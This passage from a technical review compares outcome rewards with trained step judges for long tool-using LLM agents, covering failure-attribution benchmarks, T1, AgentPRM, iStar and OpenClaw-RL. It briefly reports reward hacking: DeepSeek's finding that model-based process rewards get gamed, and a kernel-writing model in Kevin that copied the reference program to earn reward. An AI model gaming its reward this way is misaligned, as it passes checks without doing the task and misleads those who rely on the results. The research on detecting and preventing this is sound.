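| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The trained model has the best average, but only because of BFCL, where all three commercial models did worse than guessing. Guessing would score about 50%, so these models must have consistently preferred the option that the benchmark counts as wrong. One BFCL case suggests why. The user wants some files copied to another folder, and the wrong action copies them directly. This looks sensible, but the copy tool works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The trained model had seen other BFCL cases and could learn such restrictions from them. Systematic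 label errors on BFCL could produce the same pattern, and a random check of 100 cases from the whole benchmark might not reveal them.

On GTA and ToolTalk, two benchmarks not used in its training, the trained judge scored 21.8% higher than the untrained model in relative terms. Two versions trained to imitate given answers scored 13.6% and 20.4% lower than the untrained model there. Reward models built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53% on the full test, so skill at checking mathematics does not transfer to judging tool calls.

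Li and colleagues also used the judges to choose among eight candidates during tasks from GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher test accuracy produced larger gains, while those that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than having no judge.

### Finding the decisive step in longer logs

Evidence on longer trajectories comes mostly from a narrower task, in which a judge reads the log of a failed attempt and names the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled, and their logs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems, and their logs average about 50 steps.

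*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports the clearest figures on how accuracy changes with log length. The method divides a log into segments, and the model reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the others. It records which steps used which earlier results, marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and then chooses among the candidates. With the model GLM-5.2, it identified the exact step at fault in 52.7% of the Who&When failures, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven earlier methods. Its accuracy was 45.8% on logs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps.

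Finding roughly the right part of the log is easier than finding the exact step. When the same model read the whole log and answered, it was exactly right in 17.9% of cases but within three steps in 68.5%, almost as often as the full method (71.7%). But in a nine-step log, a three-step margin on either side covers most of the attempt. Choosing among plausible candidates was a large part of the difficulty. The correct step was among the method's final candidates in 83.2% of failures, but exact accuracy fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates and withheld the record of how errors spread.

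In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge and tested it on the Who&When logs, grouped by length in tokens. Accuracy did not decline steadily with length on the algorithm-generated logs, where it was 36%, 30%, 40% and 45% from the shortest group to the longest. On the hand-built logs, it fell from 50% in the shortest group to 17% in the next and 0% in the two longest.

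These results are compatible with Deng and colleagues' figures. The algorithm-generated logs are nearly all short, with the lowest group below 2,000 tokens and the highest above 2,900, so an effect of length would be hard to see. The hand-built logs run from under 3,000 tokens to over 12,000, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only six logs, with three, one, none and none correct. Both studies show a decline on long logs, but the second study adds little evidence for it. Long logs also come mainly from different systems and harder tasks, so neither study isolates the effect of length.

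Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators inserted the errors deliberately and so knew where each one was. On 300 of its text logs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of cases, and the simple whole-log prompt found it in 69.7%, up from 17.9% on Who&When. Inserted errors may stand out from the surrounding steps more than an agent's own mistakes do. The benchmark also accepts more than one answer for some logs, and many of its logs appear to be short, since Deng and colleagues treat 6 to 8 steps as an intermediate length there. A judge with 80% accuracy on inserted errors may therefore do far worse on natural failures in long attempts.

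Incomplete logs cause some of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete records. The best method that only read the log identified the right step in 30.3% of these cases. Accuracy fell to 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed, and rose to 33.3% when the judge could rerun the attempt with changes.

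With complete records, judges also located the decisive step more accurately when they read the whole log at once (28.1%) than when they read it one step at a time (16.7%). Earlier results on Who&When had shown the opposite, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes to models' difficulty in retrieving details from long text.

### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, argue that a method can score well because of where the labels sit in the log, without understanding the attempt. They built SILENT-Bench from simulated airline and retail customer service, where an agent can fail without a visible error. In three sets of failures in which the agent had mostly given up, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every other method they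 tested, including a GPT-4o judge that read the full log.

The rule succeeds because of how they assign the labels. They replay a failed attempt and check after each step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to its intended final state. The first step that makes this impossible is decisive. Most failures have no such step, because the agent looks up a few records and then hands the customer to a human without making the requested change. By convention, they then label the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. Of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66. On a smaller set of 38 confirmed cases, rules based on position did no better than chance.

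Some of the judges' poor results came from applying a different definition of "decisive". GPT-4o tended to name an early root cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to another judge, Mistral Small, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline failures and from 5% to 31% on another, which had longer attempts. Mistral Small still trailed the last-step rule on both sets.

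The objection applies much less to Who&When. The best of the simple rules (always naming the first, middle or last step) is right in 16% of the failures from algorithm-generated systems and 12% of those from hand-built systems. Always naming the second step is right in 26% of the failures from algorithm-generated systems. These rules cannot explain an overall accuracy of 52.7%, but they weaken some earlier results, such as the original paper's best score of 8.6% on hand-built systems, which is below the last-step rule's score. The 17.2% on the longest logs is also less impressive, since most of those logs probably come from hand-built systems.

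### When no single step decided the result

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varies widely. Naagarajan and Streif found none among 30 failures of one agent on airline tasks, but 87.4% among 199 failures of another on telecom support tasks. For a coding agent on SWE-bench, the share was 7.6% under a strict test that checked whether the known repair made the code pass after each step. A looser test checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the files, and 52.4% of the failures had reached a point after which it could not. Different definitions of recovery can therefore produce very different labels for the same attempts.

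Two reasonable definitions of the decisive step give different answers for the export attempt. Call 7 is decisive as defined earlier, but not under the replay definition, because the agent could still have reopened the configuration file at call 8 or call 40. Under the replay definition, the deletion at call 41 would be decisive if the task needed the old files, and otherwise no step would be. Chen and colleagues add the agents' roles to the definition. If an agent whose job was to check the settings had overlooked the mistake at call 50, they would label call 50, because the failure was still avoidable until then.

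Some failures have no decisive step even under the first definition, which Xia and colleagues write as the earliest step whose correction alone would have reversed the outcome. Suppose the export agent had misread the date format at call 7 and also dropped a required column at call 20. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a broken export, so there is no decisive step. Longer attempts offer more opportunities for such combinations. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent logs that average about 32 steps, people marked about four errors per log on average and more than one error in 81.1% of the logs.

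The definition also treats the effect of a correction as certain. By the previous section's figures, reading the right settings at call 7 would have raised the chance of success from 10% to 70%, so a rerun could still fail. A change in value can express this uncertainty and divide responsibility among several steps, while a label that names one step can do neither. The labels can still help a developer decide where to intervene first when debugging, but they are a poor measure of credit when a failure had several causes or the agent stopped too soon.

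### Human labels on longer attempts

The trajectories that people labelled for *AgentProcessBench* were short, averaging about 8.5 steps. Even the longest group, failed τ²-Bench attempts, averaged only 15.8. The 89.1% agreement at these lengths is weak evidence about labels on the much longer trajectories described in the first section.

Annotators agree less when they have to name a single step. When they first independently labeled Chen and colleagues' set of 220 failures, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible component. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

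*LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports the most direct evidence from long attempts. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read failed trajectories in full and named the step at the root of each failure. In 310 pairs of independent labels, the two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Allowing a five-step margin adds only ten points of agreement, so the disagreement is mostly not about exactly where a mistake began. In many cases the annotators had probably settled on different explanations of the failure.

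This limits how precisely such labels can score a judge. Suppose every failure has one true root step, each annotator finds it independently with the same probability *p*, and wrong answers never coincide. Two annotators then agree with probability *p*². If *p*² is 0.403, *p* is about 0.63, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator's label only about 63% of the time. *LongRCA Bench* used the labels on which annotators agreed and re-examined every case, excluding 60 of 1,200, so its final labels should be more accurate than a single annotator's. But about 70% of the trajectories in the main round of annotation started with only one completed label.

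*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much higher agreement on coding attempts, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. It covers 1,794 trajectories and more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 steps each. Its labels describe how a failure develops, including where the chain of errors starts and what causes it. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed trajectory and made the final decisions. Because both reviewers started from the same draft, some of their agreement may come from the draft rather than the trajectory.

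Longer logs have been annotated, but for other purposes. *AgentPProf* (2026), which tests a tool for analysing agents' logs on many of the available benchmarks, reports average lengths of 8 to 52 operations and calls them short to medium. One of the largest benchmarks, CodeTraceBench, has 405 trajectories of about 52 operations each, but its 2,948 human annotations mark stages of the work instead of judging each step. None of these datasets has a human correctness label for every step of trajectories that run to hundreds of steps. Estimates of step judges' accuracy at that length are therefore extrapolated from much shorter trajectories and from labels that mark one step per failure.

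## The case for rewarding only the final result

Supporters of outcome supervision accept that a final result carries little information about any one call, but they value that information because it is correct. If the accountants' program accepts the repaired export, the repair worked, however a judge might rate the search at call 30. More rollouts average out the noise in final results, but not a step judge's consistent errors. On this view, developers should spend their budget on more tasks, better tests and more rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, attributes success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation rather than large-scale human annotation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes a similar case for agents, calling programmatic rewards efficient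 and scalable because they tie training to results that a program can verify.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

The main theoretical support comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, in which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie consider a fixed set of *n* recorded trajectories, each with only its total reward. The learner fits a function r̂ that gives every step a reward, choosing it so that the step rewards in each trajectory add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then treats these fitted rewards as real ones and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm. For trajectories of H steps, the error in the predicted average reward of a new policy π is, up to a constant, at most

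|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ √( H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average reward and J_r̂(π) is its average under the fitted rewards. |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

C measures coverage, which is how well the recorded data represent what the new policy would do. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the new policy reaches that pair to how often the recorded policy did. Suppose each of 53 steps offers two options, and earlier choices do not affect later situations. The recorded policy chose at random, while the new one always takes the first option. The largest ratio is 1 divided by ½, so C is 2. But the new policy's complete trajectory would appear in the data only about once in 2⁵³ attempts, or nine quadrillion. A guarantee that depended on coverage of whole trajectories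 would therefore be useless, but the theorem requires only coverage of individual steps.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted function might overrate an early step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, which leaves the total correct. A new policy could then take the overrated step without the underrated one. Suppose, however, that the recorded trajectories reach some situation by two routes and leave it by two routes, in all four combinations. Let a₁ and a₂ be the errors on the routes in, and b₁ and b₂ the errors on the routes out. If the totals are right for all four combinations, then

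a₁ + b₁ = a₁ + b₂ = a₂ + b₁ = a₂ + b₂ = 0

This forces a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ = −a₁, so the errors also cancel for any new policy that passes through the situation on these routes. The argument requires the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends only on the current situation, not on the route to it. Situations where the errors vary a lot must be rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most C times as often as the data does. Applying this at every step adds a factor that is polynomial in H, not exponential. Individual fitted step rewards may still be wrong, so the method can compare policies but doesn't establish what each step contributed.

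Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any practical benefit of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms rather than from information missing from the final results. They also show that if the learner can run continuations, the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward. Along a trajectory, these step rewards add up, on average, to the final reward minus a constant, so the same policy maximises both. Q-values have no such guarantee as step rewards and can lead to a worse policy.

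"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a very large difference in the amount of data required at hundreds of steps, which can determine which method is practical. To keep the error in the bound fixed, the number of trajectories, *n*, has to grow with the cube of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 53 multiplies *n* by about 149, and going from 10 to 300 multiplies it by 27,000. Each 300-step trajectory is also 30 times longer, so the total number of steps grows by a factor of 810,000. These figures come from an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower.

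Coverage is a more serious problem for language models. If a situation includes all the text so far, two different routes never lead to the same situation, and the last situation contains the whole trajectory. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that step coverage essentially becomes trajectory coverage for models trained token by token. In the example above, C would rise from 2 to 2⁵³. An export agent might bring its files to the same state by different routes, but the situations would still differ because its next call depends on everything it has read. The theorem therefore offers little assurance for the long tool-use trajectories where the choice between outcome and process supervision matters most.

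The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data and proves a similar guarantee, again with a cubic dependence on the horizon. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from final results grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, but only quadratically with step rewards. The two results are compatible because the guarantee depends on coverage, which can be extremely poor. The two-step problem nevertheless shows that final results are not always nearly as good as step rewards.

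### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since labels from models may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy learns to score well without doing the task, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, and cautioned that its failed attempts did not prove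 the approach unworkable.

Some of these reasons apply to agents more than others. Tool calls mark where one step ends and the next begins, so defining a step is mostly no longer a problem. Judging a step is at least as hard for agents, as the results in the previous section show. R1's solutions were long but used no tools, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long. Its results are therefore strong evidence for outcome rewards when a program can quickly check a text answer, but little evidence about tasks that take hours to run.

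More recent work does apply final rewards to agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after training by the share of tasks they solve at least once in K attempts. Models trained with outcome-only GRPO stayed ahead of their base models as K increased, which suggests that training did more than make them more reliable at reaching solutions they could already find with repeated attempts. Models trained with PPO, or with another method that derives finer credit from outcomes, also stayed ahead, so the result does not favour outcome-only training over these alternatives.

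Larger training systems often use more than a pass-or-fail reward. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system for training general-purpose agents with GRPO that combines rewards from fixed rules with rewards from a judge model, which applies written criteria called rubrics. It also analyses rollouts for signs of reward hacking.

### T1: a graded result at the end of long tasks

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work at a Linux command line, where some tasks took more than 300 tool calls. Its model has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token. When an attempt ends, the task's own tests run, and the reward is the number of checks that pass, divided by 20. If the export task had 12 checks and the failed attempt passed nine, it would receive 0.45 instead of 0. This is outcome supervision with a graded result, because no step gets its own score,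 although the paper calls it a "dense process reward".

The team based the reward on the number of passed checks rather than the share because harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The median task has only four checks, so solving it completely earns 0.2.

PPO spreads this single reward over the attempt with its value network, or *critic*, which here is a second copy of the full model. The team trained the critic on a separate pool of 14,601 tasks before changing the policy. During the main run, the critic's predictions explained 71% to 86% of the variance in final rewards. In an earlier run without this preparation, the critic's first predictions were far worse than guessing the average. Outcome supervision at this scale still required a model to estimate the value of each situation, but that model was trained on test results rather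 than a judge's opinions.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9 |
| After supervised training | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6 |
| T1, after reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 14.6 percentage points to the supervised model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It added 4.3 points on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which has 46 tasks and gives partial credit. The 64.0% is probably slightly too high, because the checkpoint was chosen for its score on the same benchmark, but every checkpoint tested beat the supervised model. The evidence for very long tasks is weaker. Training attempts averaged about 10 calls at first and 21 later, so most were shorter than the export attempt.

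Yang and colleagues had earlier tried a pass-or-fail reward. That run peaked at 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the supervised model's 49.4%. They do not attribute the difference to the reward alone, because the run also started from the base model, used different tasks and had an unprepared critic.

T1 also shows how much work it can take to make the final result trustworthy, because a test result is reliable only if the test measures what the task asked for. A language model reviewed 15,000 tasks for problems such as hidden requirements, leaked tests and tests too weak to confirm that the goal had been met. In the first full review, it accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and found the rest borderline. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and reviewed them again.

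Waiting for results can also distort the training data. To avoid delays, the team started 560 attempts per batch, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the others. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so rewards were missing most often for the tasks where the agent had the most to learn.

### When every rollout fails

The main objection to outcome supervision is that it gives no training signal on tasks the agent cannot yet do. In GRPO, if every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. A critic does not avoid the problem, because if every attempt earns zero, an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere and the advantages are still zero.

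Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G.

| Chance of success per rollout | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | All 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

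However, larger groups do not produce more successes per rollout. At a 1% success rate, 256 rollouts yield about 2.6 successes on average, whether they form one group of 256 or 32 groups of eight on different tasks of the same difficulty. The single large group only concentrates those successes on one task. If the success rate is zero, increasing the group size does not help.

Long tasks slow group-based training further because a group cannot finish until its slowest rollout does. Yang and colleagues briefly tried GRPO with T1's tasks and graded reward, and the model scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 training steps. Their PPO run, which made one attempt per task and so covered more tasks, had reached 56.2% after 10 steps. The GRPO trial was too short to show what score it would eventually have reached.

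When successes are rare, a false one can also do more damage. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, and when it could not write a correct program itself, these copies were probably the only rollouts that earned a reward. Rare false successes have a larger effect in versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation. In these versions, a single pass among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, while a pass in a group where half succeed gets 1. Switching to a stronger model reduced the copying, but the team still had to add stricter checks.

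Another response is to start with easier tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a puzzle in which a model has to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it, and training on final results alone made no progress. Two methods that estimate the value of each step from continuations also failed, because no continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero. Using stronger models to run the continuations produced some non-zero step scores, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. When half of the training puzzles had only five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the hard ones from final results alone.

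Some of the easier puzzles did not help. After training that included puzzles with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones. Puzzles with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching. Similarly, if an easier export task had a configuration file with only the live settings, an agent could solve it without learning to check which settings apply. The experiment shows that step scores calculated from outcomes can fail for the same reason as outcome rewards, but it used one small model on a puzzle without tools and did not test a judge that scores steps independently of the final result. Developers can also extend time limits gradually, which a later section covers.

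Supervised warm-up, in which the model first imitates successful attempts, can raise the success rate above zero before reinforcement learning begins. T1's main run started from a model trained in this way. But warm-up needs a source of successful attempts, such as people, a stronger model or the agent's own rare successes, and those attempts may omit useful behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* states that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification. An export agent that imitated only direct, correct repairs would see no examples of noticing a wrong date format and going back to the configuration file.

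A graded result like T1's can distinguish between failed attempts without scoring their steps. This requires that the task have several separate checks and that the agent sometimes pass at least one. If the only check on the export is whether the accountants' program accepts the file, an attempt with one wrong date format and an attempt that changed nothing both receive zero.

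## The case for a trained judge of steps

Outcome supervision scores each attempt without using evidence from earlier ones. Suppose an agent has already failed a hundred repairs by copying a setting from a retired configuration. When it makes the same mistake at call 7 of the export task, the failed tests at call 53 still do not identify call 7 as the cause. Supporters of trained judges argue that a model could learn this pattern from past attempts and recognise it in every later one.

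Applying such a judge would also take little compute. Measuring the value after each of 53 calls with 16 continuations per call would take 848 further runs, while a trained judge only has to read the attempt. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, it can also rank rollouts in a group where all of them failed and compare possible next calls before the agent makes one. Judges often miss the decisive step, but training made small models much more accurate in the benchmarks described above.

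### Learning values from past attempts

One source of training labels is the agent's own record. *AgentPRM* collects 16 attempts at each task, with their final results and no human labels, and trains a model M to score the steps. Its loss has two parts. *Promise* is the chance of success after a step, and *progress* is the change in that chance since the previous step:

L = ½ · (M_t − Q̂_t)² + β · [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

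M_t is the score of step *t*, Q̂_t is its training target, and β, which weights progress against promise, is 1 in the experiments. The targets come from *temporal-difference learning*, which trains each estimate partly on the estimates that follow it:

δ_t = r_t + γ · M_t − M_{t−1}

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The reward r_t is zero until the last step, where it equals the final result. There it must replace the M_t term so that the result isn't counted twice, which makes the target for that step the result itself. γ discounts later rewards, and λ, set to 0.95, controls how quickly the influence of later steps fades.

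Each δ is the change in the estimated chance of success at one step. A step's target includes the δs of all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. At first, a failure at the end therefore mainly lowers the scores of the last few steps. In later rounds of training, those lower scores reduce the targets of the steps before them.

Suppose M starts at 0.4 for every call in the failed export attempt, and γ is 1. The only non-zero change is then the −0.4 at call 53. The target for call 52 falls to 0.02, but the target for call 7 falls only to 0.36, because 0.95⁴⁶ is about 0.09. In a 300-call attempt, less than a millionth of the final change would reach call 7 directly. The judge would have to learn almost everything about early calls from its own estimates for later ones.

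The progress term also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Only then does the value before a step equal the previous step's score. If the search at call 30 could have found something or nothing, a lucky find would count as progress for call 31. Tool calls often return results the agent could not have predicted, so this error has more chances to occur in longer attempts.

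*AgentPRM* tests the judge mostly by using it to guide a search. The agent keeps eight partial attempts, proposes eight next actions for each, and continues with the eight that score highest. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's success rates on WebShop and a crafting game (TextCraft), and its average reward on a grid world (BabyAI), with 90 to 100 test tasks for each.

| Task | Maximum turns | AgentPRM | Final reward copied to every step | Judge of whole attempts |
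|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 6 | 76.0 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| BabyAI | 20 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 83.7 |
| TextCraft | 20 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 43.3 |

Labels from continuations took 1.9 times as many tokens to produce on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. Judges trained on them were slightly worse, scoring 70.5 and 88.3 in the same search. The advantage on WebShop and TextCraft is large, but attempts were limited to 20 turns. The search also requires eight live copies of the environment.

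*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) had used the name AgentPRM for a different method nine months earlier. Choudhury considers this kind of search impractical where actions have uncertain effects. His judge learns from the average final reward of every attempt that reached the same history and took the same action, rather than from its own later estimates. In a long task an exact history rarely occurs twice, so this average would usually be the result of a single attempt.

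Choudhury trained the judge and the agent in turns, with 10,000 new attempts per round. On unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game with a limit of 30 actions, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. GPT-4o, which was only prompted, scored 65.7%. Success levelled off within each round, and in one longer run it fell from 82% to 70% while the judge's scores kept rising. A judge of this kind has to be retrained as the agent changes for the gains to continue, which weakens the claim that step quality can be learned once.

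### Critics for tokens and critics with extra information

PPO's critic is also a learned judge, and it avoids some of this drift by learning alongside the agent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, gave the critic two outputs, one for the value before a whole response and one for the value before each token. The response's advantage sets the average credit, and the token advantages only redistribute it within the response:

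A(k, j) = A_turn(k) + α · [A_token(k, j) − mean of A_token over response k]

Here *k* is the response, *j* is a token in it and α sets the strength of the redistribution. On WebShop, this rule reached 72.8% success, compared with 55.0% for adding the token advantages without subtracting their mean. Under Chen and colleagues' settings, every token in a response shares the same future reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. The differences in credit between tokens therefore come entirely from the critic's estimates, and the final result does not correct errors in those differences within the response.

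Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring whole responses. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, a token-level critic reached 40.6%, a response-level critic 50.7% and the combination 52.2%. The combined critic kept only the first two of the base model's 28 layers, which cut its computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop compared with a full-depth version. Success was also higher on both.

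A critic runs only during training, so it can use information that the agent won't have. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic other rollouts of the same problem and their results, but not the result of the rollout it is scoring. A critic given that result would predict it perfectly at every token, so the difference between result and prediction would always be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

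On maths problems, this extra information reduced the critic's average error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. Manvi and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using only the changes in the critic's estimates. It solved 29.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 11.5% when trained with an ordinary critic and 19.0% when trained with GRPO. When training relied mainly on final results, the better critic made no difference.

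The experiments did not involve tools, and the method would be hard to apply to long trajectories. Rollouts in the SWE-bench setup described earlier averaged 131,000 tokens, so 31 other rollouts of that length would fill about four million tokens. Shortening them would save space but could remove the step that explains why one rollout passed and another failed.

### Step rewards from two models' probabilities

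*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces iStar, a method that scores steps without setting a target for any of them. It trains a second model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones, then scores each action by whether this training made the model more or less likely to choose it.

The derivation starts with two attempts at the same task, τ₁ and τ₂. A standard model of preferences makes the probability that τ₁ is better depend on the difference in total reward:

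P(τ₁ is better) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Let π_old be the reference model, which in iStar is the policy before its latest update. Let π_φ be the model that maximises expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from π_old. If the environment's responses are predictable, π_φ satisfies

π_φ(τ) = π_old(τ) · e^(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the same for every attempt at the task. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

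R(τ) = β · log [π_φ(τ) / π_old(τ)] + β · log Z

The last term cancels when comparing two attempts at the same task. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations. The observations have the same probability under both models, so they cancel too, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over steps. Each term in the sum is one step's reward:

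r_t = β · log [π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history)]

The experiments set β to 0.05. At that value, a misreading that is a quarter as likely under π_φ as under π_old would receive 0.05 × log(¼), or about −0.07. An action that is twice as likely under π_φ would receive about +0.03.

Training π_φ compares only the totals, so errors in individual step rewards can cancel out, as in the fitted rewards of the previous section. In an earlier version of the work, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that each reward is an approximately unbiased estimate of its action's contribution. But their proof shows only that the rewards in an attempt add up to its underlying quality plus a constant, which does not determine any individual reward. The main text of the 2026 version makes the narrower claim that the method learns a reward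 function for steps from preferences between whole trajectories.

In training, Liu and colleagues standardise the step rewards across all the rollouts in a group and add them to each rollout's standardised final result. On WebShop, this raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% compared with the same algorithm using only final results. On a visual box-pushing puzzle, it raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. They also trained agents for social role-play, where scores on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as up to 14% and 48%.

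The same ratio could score individual tokens, but an agent's tools respond only to the complete call. Two phrasings of the same reasoning may lead to the same command even when their token probabilities are very different. Token rewards would count this difference in wording as a difference in quality, while a step reward adds up all the tokens, so some of the noise cancels. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, token rewards reached 82.0% and step rewards 89.1%.

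Longer attempts make the labels less informative, because each pair still gives only one comparison, spread over more steps. If every attempt fails, there are no pairs of successes and failures to learn from. The second model must also compute the probability of every action given what the agent had read. In these experiments, prompts held at most 6,144 tokens, and on WebShop they included only recent steps, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on attempts of more than 50 steps or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

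### Judging a step by the response to it

A user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, and an error message usually means that a command failed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use these responses to judge the action that came before them. The judge is an ordinary language model, prompted instead of trained. It reads an action and the response that followed, and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. For agents with a checkable task, the method asks the judge *m* times and adds the average vote to the final result *o*:

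reward for step t = o + (v₁ + … + v_m) / m

This is the only one of these designs that can judge a step without needing more text as the attempt gets longer. But the next response may not reveal the mistake. In the export attempt, the mistyped file name at call 4 produces an error and would probably get −1, although it did no harm. Call 7, where the misreading occurs, returns a normal configuration file, so the response shows no sign of the mistake. At call 53, the tests fail, and a careless judge might penalise the agent for running them, even though it was right to do so.

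The votes can also outweigh the result. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a step with a vote of +1 in a failed rollout gets the same reward as a neutral step in a successful one. To turn rewards into advantages, Wang and colleagues compare steps with the same number across rollouts. This works at step 2, when most rollouts are in similar situations. By step 40, the agent may be running its final tests in one rollout and still searching for the fault in another, so the comparison partly measures how far each rollout has progressed. If only one rollout reaches step 90, there is nothing to compare that step with.

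Adding the votes raised the final score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that solves competition maths problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The second agent was tested on tasks it had trained on, with a limit of 30 steps. The system also trained software and command-line agents, with limits of 20 and 10 steps respectively, but these were not included in the comparison with training on final results alone. The judge needed additional computing resources.

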